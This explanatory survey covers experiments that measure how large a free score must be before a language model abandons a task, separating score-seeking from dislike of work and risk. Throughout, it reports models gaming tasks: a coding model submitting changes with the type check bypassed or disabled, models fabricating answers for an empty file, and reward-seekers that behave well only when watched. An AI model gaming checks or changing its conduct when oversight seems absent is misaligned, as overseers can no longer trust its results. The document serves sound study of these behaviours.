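# Measuring how large a free score must be before a language model gives up a task

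## The choice between working and taking a free score

Developers train language models partly by scoring their work and making high-scoring work more likely. To test how far a model's later choices depend on scores, an experimenter can offer it a choice between a task that earns a score, S, if the model succeeds, and a free score, f, that it can take at once without doing the task. The experimenter then varies f to find where the model gives up the task and takes the free score. Biologists have long run similar experiments on animals, for instance to see how much heat or cold an animal will tolerate for better food. In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the idea to language models, testing how they trade off game points against described feelings of pain or pleasure.

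Much of the interest in this choice comes from outcome-reward training, a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts a problem, a grader marks the result, and an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to make attempts like the well-marked ones more probable. The grader may be a set of tests for a computer program, an answer key for a mathematics problem, or another model. The mark does not reflect why the model answered as it did. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* that a model that pursues the grader's judgment therefore behaves identically to one that pursues what its designers intended, as long as the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

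### Reward-seeking and reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend, whatever the motive. Reward-seeking means choosing actions because the model expects them to score well with whatever grades them. In *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, Meinke (2026) complains that people keep confusing the two and sets out the four ways they can combine.

A model can hack without seeking reward. Meinke's example is the well-known program that learned to play a boat-racing game and drove in circles collecting points instead of finishing the race. It scored highly by unintended means, but it had no concept of reward to aim at. A model can also seek reward without hacking. For example, on a coding task, it might notice that it could write the expected test answers into the program, but write an honest solution because it reasons that a grader would probably catch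 the trick. If it instead uses the trick because it concludes that this would raise its score, it is both seeking reward and hacking. A model that solves the problem as asked, without considering how its work will be graded, is doing neither.

Language models, unlike the boat program, have a concept of reward, but they can still hack out of habit. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a shorter account of the same research, gives the example of a model that always marks difficult tests as ones to skip, without ever reasoning about what earns reward. The distinction between habit and reward-seeking matters to Meinke because a competent reward-seeker behaves well under oversight and may stop once it predicts that graders are absent or easy to fool. Meinke sometimes prefers the name "score-seeking", since the model need not have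 its training reward in mind, only some form of oversight that it imagines. A free score fits only this wider sense, because it is just a number in a prompt and doesn't change the model's parameters.

### Why exploit rates do not settle the motive

Researchers usually study this behaviour by building tasks with a loophole and counting how often models use it. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026) built eight such settings for *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*. In one, the model has to complete a batch of tasks, but one task file is empty and an automatic check looks only for an answer in the right format. The model exploits the setting if it makes up an answer and leaves no note that the file was empty. In four pairs of openly available models, the version with further reinforcement learning on reasoning exploited the settings between 32% and 170%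 more often than its predecessor. This is good evidence that the training matters, but much weaker evidence about motive. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the exploiting carries over from exploits that training rewarded and how much comes from the general style of reasoning that such training teaches.

An exploit rate also mixes motive with skill. Some of the earlier models in those pairs made too little progress in the more complicated settings to reach an opportunity to cheat. A model that does find the loophole may leave it alone because it expects detection or because its training discourages cheating. In either case, the experimenter doesn't learn how much the model valued the score.

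A model can respond to a heavier workload by quitting more often, which the exploit rate doesn't measure. In *Separating cheating and aversion in task gaming*, an open coding model, Qwen-3-Coder-30B, had to add an automatic check to a small Python package whose code already contained 10, 51 or 258 errors of the kind the check looks for. The model could fix the errors or cheat by getting the change through with the check bypassed or disabled. Cheating did not detectably increase with the number of errors, although with 100 runs at each level the experiment could only have detected a change of about 19 percentage points or more. But the number of runs in which the model gave up without submitting anything rose from 58 at 10 errors to 76 at 258. The model had made no edits in 1 of those 58 runs and in 71 of those 76.

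Researchers can learn more about a model's motives by changing one circumstance at a time. *Why do models task-game?* does this mainly with DeepSeek v4 Pro, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and finds that the model's cheating depends on what it believes about oversight, how capable it thinks the grader is, and whether partial success earns points. A fixed habit therefore cannot fully explain the cheating, at least for this model. It is less clear how much of the cheating each belief accounts for, and on oversight the researchers claim only to have shown that the effect exists.

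The experimenter offers a free score openly instead of leaving a loophole for the model to find. The rules allow the model to take the score, and taking it requires no skill. A refusal therefore cannot be due to the model failing to find the offer, and accepting is not cheating. However, models may distrust statements about scoring in a prompt, or recognise the set-up as a test and act on a guess about what the tester wants. This is why Højmark and colleagues instil beliefs about the grader through further training instead of stating them in the prompt.

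### The indifference point

The indifference point, or switching point, is the free score at which the model takes the offer half the time. Below it the model mostly works, and above it the model mostly takes the free score. The same prompt can lead to different choices on different runs because language models usually generate their answers with some randomness. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) uses the same term for a closely related quantity, the level of confidence at which a model is equally likely to answer a question or decline it.

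A single offer gives only a loose bound on a model's switching point. Suppose a model turns down 60 free points and works for a possible 100. If the refusal was not a fluke, the switching point is above 60, but it could as easily be 61 as 99. Repeating the offer fifty times shows whether the refusal was a fluke, but the result can still be ambiguous. A model that takes the 60 points in half of the runs may have its switching point at 60, or it may be ignoring the numbers and picking at random, in which case it would also take 5 points or 95 points half the time. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter needs to test a range of offers. Plotting the share of acceptances against the size of the free score gives a choice curve, which rises from near 0 to near 1 if the model weighs the offer and stays flat if it does not.

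Sometimes a model's choices barely change across the tested range. In a game set by Keeling and colleagues, choosing the number 3 earned the most points but also brought a described pain, with an intensity from 1 to 10. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Command R+ chose 3 while the pain was mild and mostly stopped choosing it past some intensity. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided the pain however slight it was. A single trial at intensity 9 would probably not have revealed this difference. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) ran a version of the game with consequences such as shutdown, closer human oversight or free time, and found a switching point inside the tested range in only 15 of 48 combinations of model and consequence. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well behave differently.

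An experimenter also cannot assume that a promised payoff will change a model's behavior. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) used repeated choices to infer how each of seven models ranked various outcomes, then promised high-ranked or low-ranked outcomes as prizes for good writing. Blind judges preferred the text written for a high-ranked prize 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. A stated scoring rule had far more effect in the Python experiment. With 258 errors, the model started real repairs in 1 of 100 runs when told in the prompt that grading was all-or-nothing, and in 41 of 100 when promised credit in proportion to the errors fixed, though it never received any credit.

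### Experiments so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to vary both the size of the free score and the effort the task requires. Several studies cover parts of this design. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) varies the guaranteed credit that a model gets for answering "I don't know". Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, vary the amount of work but offer no score. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, attach a fixed promise of $1,000 to one of two tasks. *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) sets coin rewards against content that models prefer. The number games and the Python experiment trade points against unpleasant consequences and vary the workload.

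The abstention experiment comes closest to this choice. Under one wording of its rule, a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns nothing and "I don't know" earns 0.75, so the model can get three quarters of the score for a correct answer without answering. The experimenters vary that fraction, but the task is always to answer a question.

### An invented example

Nobody seems to have run the full experiment, so this example uses invented figures. A model can convert N numbers, for example from ordinary digits to Roman numerals, a task Wang and colleagues gave to their twenty models. It receives S = 100 points if every conversion is right and nothing otherwise. Alternatively, it can take f points immediately and convert nothing. The model succeeds 95% of the time with 10 numbers, 80% with 40 and 50% with 160. The experimenter varies f at each length and finds indifference points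 of 90, 65 and 20, respectively.

These figures mean little without a baseline. Three simple choosers, each of which knows its own chance of success, are enough for comparison.

A pure score-maximiser compares the free score with the task's expected score, p times S, where p is the chance of success and S is the score for success. With 40 numbers, the expected score is 80 points, so the score-maximiser turns down any free score below 80 and takes any above it.

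A chooser that dislikes work acts as if it lost points for doing the conversions. If the deduction is 5 points for 10 numbers, 15 for 40 and 30 for 160, its switching points are exactly those of the invented model. "Dislike" here describes a pattern of choices and implies nothing about feelings.

A chooser that values doing the task acts as if the work earned a bonus. Suppose the bonus is 10 points, whether or not the conversions are correct. With 10 numbers to convert, this chooser would turn down a free 100 points, the full task score, and accept a 5% risk of scoring nothing, which no score-maximiser would do. Such a chooser is plausible, since *Why do models task-game?* describes models that kept optimising a piece of code after receiving a message that the request had closed and needed no further work.

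| Numbers to convert (invented example) | Chance of success | Score-maximiser switches at | Work-disliker switches at | Task-valuer switches at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 95 | 90 | 105 |
| 40 | 80% | 80 | 65 | 90 |
| 160 | 50% | 50 | 20 | 60 |

Real models may well differ in which of these they resemble. In the coin experiment in *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Claude Sonnet 3.7 optimised for coins with no apparent reluctance. Claude Opus 4 found the same exploit in several runs, but its output expressed strong conflict about using it, and in one run it vetoed its own further visits to the experiment's rooms.

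The invented model's lowest switching point, 20 points for 160 numbers, is too low to be a sign of greed for points. The task offers 100 points but is worth 50 on average, so a score-maximiser gives it up only when the free score reaches 50. An interest in scores can lower the switching point to that level from the task-valuer's 60, but not to 20. When offered 30 points, the invented model usually takes them, losing 20 points on average each time. It appears to accept a lower score to avoid the work. It might also be underestimating its ability, since a model that put its own chance of success at 20% would switch at the same point even if it had no dislike of work.

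Comparisons across task lengths must also account for how often the model succeeds. Between 10 and 160 numbers, the invented model's switching point falls by 70 points. The score-maximiser's falls by 45 over the same range because longer batches fail more often, which leaves 25 points to attribute to the extra labour. An experimenter who lengthened the task without measuring the success rate would have attributed all 70 points to labour.

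## Making a task costly to a language model

Lengthening a task makes it more demanding, but may not make it a burden to a language model. Work takes up people's time and tires them. A model doesn't get tired, and its users or developer pay for the computing. Training may still teach a model to act as if work were a burden. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* that the developer of Kimi K3 penalised the model during training for exceeding a budget of tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. The developer of another model, Inkling, penalised it for each token. A model trained like this might turn down a long task because long answers used to lower its score. It would then be hard to separate its dislike of work from an interest in scores, since the scoring produced the dislike.

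### What counts as effort

The simplest measure of effort is the number of tokens the model writes. Wang and colleagues count the tokens in both the answer and any reasoning the model writes before it. They list this measure among their limitations but consider it the best proxy available.

A token count can reflect how much work a task requires or how much effort the model put in. Nahum and colleagues used answer length as a sign of effort and found that models wrote shorter answers when the prompt called the task meaningless. An experimenter who looks only at tokens could therefore mistake a large task done carelessly for a small one. It is safer to set the workload by the number of items, which the experimenter controls and which appears in the prompt, and to use tokens to measure how much work the model did.

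The number of reasoning tokens might also show how demanding a single question is. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) compares this number with the time people took on the same questions, which involved finding the most likely explanation. It finds a highly significant correlation for GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, after controlling for question length. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) makes a similar comparison on 50 items built around made-up words and finds no general match, although o4-mini did write more on the items that took people longer. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* (2026) calls token count a coarse proxy for computation and suggests that the depth of processing in the network's layers may capture effort better. On this evidence, comparing token counts across different lengths of one task is safer than comparing them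 across different kinds of task.

When a model works as an agent, running commands and reading the results over many steps, the tokens it writes account for only a small part of the computing. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, tracked eight models on 500 real software problems. Most of the cost came from the text that the models read, because an agent rereads the whole history at every step. For such tasks, the number of steps or the total token count measures the workload better than the number of tokens written. Either measure needs several runs, because the most expensive of four runs on the same problem typically used about twice as many tokens as the cheapest, and up to 30 times as many.

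Many models also have a setting, usually called reasoning effort, that controls how much they compute. Sun and colleagues found that, on tasks a model solved at every setting, the highest setting could cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest. Turning reasoning off did not always save work. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, needed 21.5 calls per task with reasoning off and 5.4 on the low setting. The setting can also change the method a model uses. In one set of software tasks, GPT-5.6-sol looked up the official fix in the project's history 15.9% of the time on low and 75.0% on extra high. An experimenter should therefore choose a setting before making any offers and keep it constant, or the same list of numbers will represent different amounts of work.

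### Why difficulty is a poor substitute

Making the task harder instead of longer would worsen the problem in the invented example, where more frequent failures on long lists lowered even the score-maximiser's switching point.

Models seem to respond to their chance of success. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) offered models a series of contracts to solve Python problems. A model that accepted a contract had to do the work, and gained $1 if it succeeded or lost $1 if it failed. Declining earned $0, in effect a free score of zero. A model maximizing only expected profit should therefore accept whenever it estimates that success is more likely than failure. They found that the models' decisions were approximately rational given their own estimates of success, though several models were also risk-averse. Harder contracts would have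 led these models to decline more often even if they had no objection to the work.

It is also hard to judge from human experience how difficult a task is for a model. In *Artificial Effort* (2026), Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues gave 23 models eight tasks that economists use to make people exert themselves. The models added three numbers correctly every time, but on average they counted the zeros in a grid correctly in only 27% of attempts and solved small sudoku puzzles in 25%. The best model on each of these two hard tasks reached 85%, and newer models may do better. Counting zeros is dull for a person but not especially difficult, while for most of these models it would have been a test of ability.

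Expert ratings don't solve the problem, because they only weakly predict how many tokens a model will use. Bai and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.32 between token use and experts' estimates of how long each software problem would take a professional developer. Of the problems rated at under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. The eight models also generally spent more tokens on problems they all failed than on problems they all solved, and for Kimi K2 the difference was about 2 million tokens. Difficulty can therefore raise the workload and the failure rate together, in which case the experimenter can't tell which one changed the model's choice.

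Long, easy tasks reduce this problem without removing it. Suppose a model converts each number correctly 99.5% of the time and its errors are independent. Under an all-or-nothing rule, its chance of earning the points is 0.995 raised to the power of the list's length, which is 95% for 10 numbers, 82% for 40 and 45% for 160. If the experimenter instead awards points in proportion to the share of correct conversions, the expected score is 99.5 out of 100 at every length. A fall in the switching point would then be much better evidence that the model avoids the work, provided that it understands the rule and knows how accurate it is.

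### Making the model carry out its choice

A model gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical question about which task it would rather do, so its answer may just be what an assistant would be expected to say. Wang and colleagues therefore required models to name a task on the first line of the response and then do it. They compare this with the standard principle in experimental economics that participants should have something to gain by revealing their real preferences.

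Nahum and colleagues also told models to pick one of two tasks and do it, using 1,500 pairs of tasks. But they stopped each model right after it had made and briefly justified its choice, and kept only the choice. In a separate experiment with long occupational tasks, Wang and colleagues similarly cut the work off after 300 tokens to save money. The models could not know in advance that they would be stopped. A language model writes from beginning to end, so stopping it later cannot change a choice it has already written. In a single trial, the shortened design should therefore give the same choices as the full one if the prompts are identical.

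Without the finished work, however, the experimenter cannot check what the choice meant. A model might turn down a free score, convert the first 20 of 160 numbers and report the task as complete. It would then have chosen a much smaller task than the one on offer. Skipping the work is also risky when one conversation contains several offers, because the earlier turns show that the model never had to finish anything. Barkan and colleagues avoided this by having the model do every contract it accepted and by keeping its earlier work and results in its context.

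Reasoning models can cause the opposite problem by doing the work before they choose. Barkan and colleagues turned reasoning off when they asked for forecasts on short coding problems, because a model could otherwise solve the problem in its hidden reasoning first. In a free-score experiment, a model that has already converted all 160 numbers has little work left to avoid, so it would probably turn down a high free score, and the experimenter might conclude that the model doesn't avoid work. Turning reasoning off would prevent this but would also change the model under study. It may be better to state the number of items, show one or two examples and hold back the full list until the model has chosen.

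### The tedium experiment

Wang and colleagues tested directly whether models avoid longer tasks. They offered 20 models from ten providers a choice between two versions of the same task, one with twice as many items as the other. The three tedious tasks were converting Fahrenheit to Celsius, sorting words alphabetically and writing numbers as Roman numerals. The three creative tasks were writing crossword clues, inventing joke expansions for acronyms and composing one-sentence metaphors. For most tasks, the five pairs of lengths ranged from 5 versus 10 items to 80 versus 160. The metaphor pairs ranged from 1 versus 2 to 16 versus 32, because each metaphor takes more text. Each model made 30 choices per pair, or 900 in all, and the researchers randomised which version came first.

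For each model and task, they then fitted the curve

P(chooses shorter) = σ(a + b · log₂ T),

where T is the average number of tokens that the shorter version takes and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The constant a captures a general leaning towards the shorter version, and b captures how that leaning changes each time the task doubles in length. If b were 0.5, for instance, each doubling would multiply the odds of choosing the shorter version by about 1.65.

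The researchers averaged each curve over that model's middle range of lengths to get its typical probability of choosing the shorter version. They then subtracted the average for creative tasks from the average for tedious ones. If a model's choices depended only on length, it would avoid long lists of metaphors as much as long lists of conversions, and the difference would be near zero. The models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious.

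The gap was larger in more capable models, as ranked by the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the correlation between capability and the gap was 0.83 (p = 0.01). The more capable of these models chose shorter tedious tasks and longer creative ones. Among the nine that answered without reasoning, the correlation was 0.58 (p = 0.10), and it came mainly from the tedious tasks. The researchers excluded the remaining two models, which choose when to reason, from these correlations. With only nine models in each group, the trend is reasonably convincing for the reasoning models and only suggestive for the others. Its direction was the same under six other measures of capability, though its strength varied a good deal.

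Wang and colleagues conclude that models dislike tedium itself. The creative tasks rule out a simple preference for short answers, but temperature conversions, unlike jokes, can be factually wrong, and a longer list offers more chances to make a mistake. A model that avoids errors would also choose short lists of conversions and accept long lists of jokes. The fitted curve includes the number of tokens but not the model's accuracy, so it cannot separate tedium from the risk of error. A model might also assume that a user who asks for metaphors would like more to choose from.

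Both options in this experiment are work, and neither earns a score. The result can show that a model tends to avoid long lists of conversions, but not how many points it would give up to avoid one. Adding a free score would make that measurable. Wang and colleagues argue that their experiment suffers less than most if models realise that they are being tested, because neither choice is obviously right. A model offered free points, however, might infer that a good assistant is supposed to turn them down and work.

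### The type-error experiment

In the Python experiment described earlier, Qwen-3-Coder-30B could avoid the work entirely. Its prompt included an instruction to fix any type errors that came up, which are places where the code's labels for kinds of data are missing or inconsistent. The full results, from 100 runs at each number of errors, also show how long the model worked before giving up.

| Existing errors | Runs that gave up | Of these, runs with no edits | Median steps before giving up | Submitted with a workaround | Submitted after fixing the errors |
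|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 58 | 1 (2%) | 56 | 25 | 15 |
| 51 | 64 | 50 (78%) | 20 | 33 | 0 |
| 258 | 76 | 71 (93%) | 17 | 22 | 0 |

The workarounds are the runs that the experimenters count as cheating. The model gave up more often as the number of errors increased, but how it gave up changed more. With 10 errors, it usually worked for a long time before giving up, while with 51 or more it usually ran the check about twice and stopped without repairing anything.

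The experimenters think the model was reacting to the raw number of errors, which they call a reflex. Although it saw the full list, they think it never worked out how long the repairs would take, for example by fixing a few and timing itself. They admit that the count was a fairly good guide to the work involved, since each error needed about one line of repair. The evidence for a reflex is limited because this model doesn't write out any reasoning, so it may have made an estimate that never appeared in its output.

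If they are right, a switching point could depend more on the number in the prompt than on the work the task requires. An experimenter could test this by changing the count while keeping the work roughly constant, for example by comparing a request for 160 short conversions with a request for 40 long ones that takes about as many tokens. A model that responds to the workload should have similar switching points for both, after the experimenter allows for any difference in success.

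Some of the runs that ended early may not have been refusals. In one run with 258 errors, the model reported that the check had correctly blocked its change, and treated this as a success. In another, it decided that the existing errors were not part of the job. These look more like misreadings of the task than attempts to avoid it. A model's choice to take a free score is easier to interpret, because the model has explicitly chosen not to do the task.

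With 258 errors, 41 runs in 100 began real repairs under proportional credit, compared with 1 under all-or-nothing grading and 2 under the original prompt, which didn't mention grading. None of the 41 runs finished the job, and there were 12 workarounds under each grading rule. The figure of 41 probably understates the effect of proportional credit, since 18 of the runs under that rule were still making repairs when they reached the limit of 100 steps.

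A pure score-maximiser with no dislike of work would have made the same switch, because the two rules give very different expected scores. The switch therefore doesn't show that the model overcame a dislike of work to earn points. Repairing all 258 errors would not fit within 100 steps, so an honest attempt had an expected score of almost zero under the all-or-nothing rule, while every repair earned something under the proportional rule. The proportional wording also made it clear that fixing errors was what counted, which may have corrected the misreadings. The model's output doesn't help to decide between these explanations, because it mentioned grading in only 7 of the 100 runs with partial credit and in 19 of the 100 all-or-nothing runs, where it did less work.

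### Calibrating an effort scale

Before offering any free scores, an experimenter can have the model do the task many times at each length and record how many tokens it uses and how often it succeeds. The model version, reasoning setting, prompt and scoring rule should match those used in the later offers. The prompt's wording matters because the way a task is specified can substantially change the number of tokens it takes, as *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) shows for coding tasks. The paper also found that a probe using few tokens can predict how many a new task will take, which could let the experimenter skip some of the full runs when the tasks take many tokens.

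The number of runs limits how precisely the experimenter can interpret the switching point. If a model succeeds in 80 out of 100 runs, its true success rate could plausibly be from about 72% to 88%. If the task is worth 100 points, the score-maximising threshold is uncertain by about 8 points in either direction. A difference of less than 8 points between that threshold and the switching point would be weak evidence about the model's attitude to work.

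The experimenter should also ask the model, in separate conversations and before it sees the items, how many tokens it expects to use and how likely it is to succeed. The model chooses based on these expectations, which may be wrong. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on tasks in a computer terminal, and all were overconfident, by between 13 and 41 percentage points. The error was slightly larger on the harder of two benchmarks, because the models' forecasts fell by less than their success rates. Barkan and colleagues also found overconfidence in every model they tested. Bai and colleagues found that models systematically underestimated their token use, and that the correlation between forecast and actual use never exceeded 0.39.

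These errors can considerably change how much a model appears to dislike work. The table below adds invented calibration figures for the hypothetical model from the first section, which received 100 points only if it got every conversion right.

| Numbers to convert (invented example) | Tokens used | Tokens forecast | Success rate | Success forecast | Switching point |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 200 | 95% | 97% | 90 |
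| 40 | 900 | 500 | 80% | 90% | 65 |
| 160 | 1,800 | 900 | 50% | 75% | 20 |

Based on the measured success rates, the model gives up 5, 15 and 30 points to avoid the work at the three list lengths. That is one point for every 60 tokens at each length, so its dislike of work looks constant. Measured per number converted, the same dislike appears to shrink from half a point to about a fifth of a point, because the model writes fewer tokens per number in longer lists.

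If the model acts on its forecasts, it believes it is giving up 7, 25 and 55 points. That is 3.5 points per 100 tokens it expects to write for the shortest list, rising to 6.1 for the longest. The same switching points would then imply that the model dislikes work more than the measured figures suggest, and increasingly so as the task gets longer. Since Barkan and colleagues found that models' decisions fitted their stated estimates, an experimenter should calculate the result with both the forecasts and the measured figures.

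## Setting the size and certainty of the free score

After measuring how often the model succeeds at each task length, the experimenter chooses which free scores to offer. A natural starting point is the score at which a chooser that cared only about points would be indifferent between taking it and attempting the task.

### The score-maximising threshold

The pure score-maximiser switches to the free score at f = pS, because working earns it pS points on average when failure scores 0. In the invented example, this threshold is 95, 80 and 50 points for 10, 40 and 160 numbers. A penalty for failure would lower all three. If any mistake meant a score of −20, for instance, the threshold for 40 numbers would be 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 20 = 76.

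Economists call such a chooser risk-neutral, because it considers only the average outcome and not how much the outcomes vary. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (2026) uses the same standard to measure language models' attitudes to risk. It compares a bet with a 50% chance of each of two payoffs against a safe payment, to find the certainty equivalent, the safe payment that the model values the same as the bet. A risk-averse model's certainty equivalent is lower than the bet's average payoff. The study also uses price lists, which are series of such choices and can also test whether a model chooses consistently.

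Real choices are noisier than this rule suggests. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) models the choice between a gamble and a sure amount as

P(gamble) = σ(k · [V_gamble − V_sure]),

where σ is the logistic function, each V is the value that the chooser places on an option, and k sets how reliably it picks the better one. When the two values are equal, the probability is one half whatever k is. For a risk-neutral chooser the values are just the expected scores, so this kind of noise makes the choice curve flatter but leaves the switching point at pS.

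### What the gap contains

The distance between the threshold and the model's actual switching point is the gap, c = pS − indifference point. In the invented example it is 5, 15 and 30 points. The calculations so far have treated all of it as the price of avoiding work, which is only right if the model doesn't mind risk and places no value on the task. In general,

c = dislike of risk + dislike of work − value placed on the task,

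with each term measured in points.

Because the free score is certain and the score from the task is not, a risk-averse model would accept fewer than 80 certain points in place of the 40 conversions even if the conversions took no effort. A model that values the task would require more points to give it up. A gap of zero is therefore poor evidence that a model is purely maximising its score, since a 10-point aversion to work and a 10-point preference for the task would cancel out.

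### A matched lottery

The experimenter can isolate the effect of risk by replacing the task with a lottery that gives the same score with the same probability but needs no work. For 40 numbers, the model would choose between f points for certain and an 80% chance of 100 points, which averages 80 points. Suppose the invented model switches at 74, giving up 6 points to avoid risk. It switches at 65 on the real task, which is 15 points below the average, so the other 9 points are due to the work.

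One simple curve that produces this result gives x points a utility of x^0.74. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* also includes this form of expected utility among its models. If the invented model follows that curve at every length, its full results look like this.

| Numbers to convert (invented example) | Score-maximising threshold | Switching point for the lottery | Switching point for the task | Gap due to risk | Gap due to work |
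|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95 | 93 | 90 | 2 | 3 |
| 40 | 80 | 74 | 65 | 6 | 9 |
| 160 | 50 | 39 | 20 | 11 | 19 |

Risk accounts for roughly two fifths of the gap at each length. After subtracting that share, the model still gives up more points to avoid longer lists, but the rate falls from one point for every 60 tokens to about one for every 100.

The 9 points for 40 numbers are a net figure, because a model that chooses the lottery avoids the labour but also gives up anything it values about doing the task. Its dislike of the work could be 19 points, offset by a 10-point bonus for doing the task. An experimenter can look for a bonus by letting the model choose between converting the numbers and doing nothing, with no score for either. A model that regularly chooses to convert them either values the task or assumes that the user wants it done.

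Wu, Tam and colleagues (2025), in *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?*, ran something close to this control. They gave models multiple-choice questions with four options, stated the points for right and wrong answers, and let the models refuse for zero points. In a "pure gambling" version, they removed the question and left only a bet with four choices, worded in 100 different ways. The models made much better decisions on the bet than on the questions. Under one rule, a right answer earned nothing and a wrong one lost a point, so answering could never beat refusing. The models refused only 6% to 42% of graduate-level science questions under this rule, but turned down the equivalent bet 93% to 99% of the time.

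The lottery control also has a weakness. Wu and colleagues think that the models could reason about expected values in isolation but struggled when they also had to answer a question and judge their own confidence. Splitting the decision into separate prompts raised GPT-4o's average score on the science questions from −3.21 to −0.05, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 8 for a wrong one. Refusing every question would have scored 0. Two early reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, also improved, though newer models may not need separate prompts.

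A model might switch at different points for the lottery and the task because the lottery prompt states the odds, while the task leaves the model to estimate them. The experimenter would then mistake a failure of reasoning for a dislike of work. Giving the success rate in both prompts should reduce this problem. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) either states the odds to models or shows them a history of 20 or 100 past payoffs. A free-score experiment could likewise state the odds, or it could show the model a record of its earlier successes and failures at the task and a matching record of wins and losses for the lottery.

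### The model's own estimate of its chances

The threshold pS uses the measured success rate, but the invented model's forecasts were too high. For 40 numbers, it expected to succeed 90% of the time but succeeded 80% of the time. Measured from its forecast, the gap is 25 points instead of 15. On the curve above, a 90% lottery is worth 87 certain points, so 3 of the 25 points are due to risk and 22 to work. The estimate for work was only 9 points with a lottery at the true success rate, because overconfidence had made the task look more attractive than it was. It is worth running the lottery at both the measured and forecast success rates.

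That correction is only as reliable as the model's stated confidence. Barkan and colleagues checked whether models' decisions about coding contracts fitted their stated chances of success. They grouped the decisions by the model's profit so far and looked in each group for a cut-off in the stated chance above which the model accepted. The cut-offs correctly predicted nearly all of the decisions.

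The same cut-offs gave a measure of risk aversion. At the cut-off p, a model is indifferent between declining and risking $1 to gain $1, so

p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w),

where w is its profit so far and u(w) is how much it values having that profit. By setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1, the researchers could calculate the remaining values one at a time. Every model came out risk-averse at every level of profit. The prompt may have contributed to this, since it told the models to decline any contract they were not confident of completing.

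*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) found that models' stated confidence stayed level as the penalty for wrong answers rose, which is reasonable because the questions were no harder. But the models did not decline enough questions to match the higher penalty, and their scores on the hardest sets fell well below zero. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* notes that applying a cut-off to the stated confidence afterwards would have improved the results, so the models had useful information that their choices did not reflect. It also cites work in which models were insensitive to the required confidence level after reinforcement learning with that level in the prompt.

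These findings are compatible because Barkan and colleagues showed that choices followed confidence when the stakes were fixed at $1. A free-score experiment also needs the model's cut-off to move when the stakes change, and the evidence for that is weaker. An experimenter can at least record the model's stated confidence and the measured difficulty of each task. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* uses both to predict whether a model will decline a question, so that an apparent effect of confidence cannot simply be an effect of harder questions.

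### How much attitudes to risk vary

Risk would matter less for comparisons between models if they all disliked it equally, but they don't appear to. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, had twelve models choose between pairs of investment portfolios. The prompt gave each portfolio's expected return, m, and its standard deviation, s, which measures how widely the returns vary. The models answered with a single letter and no reasoning. The researchers then fitted the formula

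value = m − r(m² + s²),

in which r is zero for a model that considers only the expected return and positive for one that is risk-averse.

All twelve models were risk-averse, but r ranged from 0.0031 for Qwen 3 8B to 0.0114 for Ministral 3 8B. Suppose one portfolio has a return of 6% and a standard deviation of 10%, and another has a return of 12% and a standard deviation of 30%. Under the formula, the riskier portfolio is better only when r is below about 0.0066, so Qwen would choose it and Ministral would choose the safer one. If models differ as much over points, two that dislike work equally could have quite different switching points, and ranking models by the raw gap would partly rank them by how cautious they are.

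An experimenter can't simply use these published figures to correct for risk. With Ministral's r, the formula peaks at a return of about 44%, so applied to points it would rank a certain 100 points below a certain 44. The estimates also varied with the layout of the options and whether reasoning was allowed. For Llama 3.1 8B, r was 0.0091 with the original wording and 0.0002 with the same portfolios in a compact layout. Allowing reasoning with the original wording gave 0.0050. The lottery should therefore use the same points, layout and reasoning setting as the task offer.

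Developers can also change a model's attitude to risk through training. Buchanan and Foster trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B towards r = 0.0001 and another towards r = 0.0045. They measured 0.00009 and 0.0046 on portfolios the models had not seen in training. Such training could move a model's switching point without changing how it responds to work, which is another reason to repeat the lottery for each new version.

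### Offers of nothing and of the full task score

Offers at the two ends of the range test whether the model understands the choice. At f = 0, working on the task cannot score less than the free option and might score more, so a score-maximiser always works on the task. At f = S, the free score equals the highest score the task can give, so a score-maximiser takes it unless it is certain to succeed, in which case the options are equally good.

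A model can fail one of these checks without having misunderstood. The invented task-valuer rejects a free 100 points when it has only 10 numbers to convert, because it switches at 105. A model could also accept f = 0 because its dislike of the work outweighs the task's expected score. If a model rejects 100 free points and accepts 0 on the same task, its behavior is harder to explain by either preference, and it probably isn't responding to the numbers.

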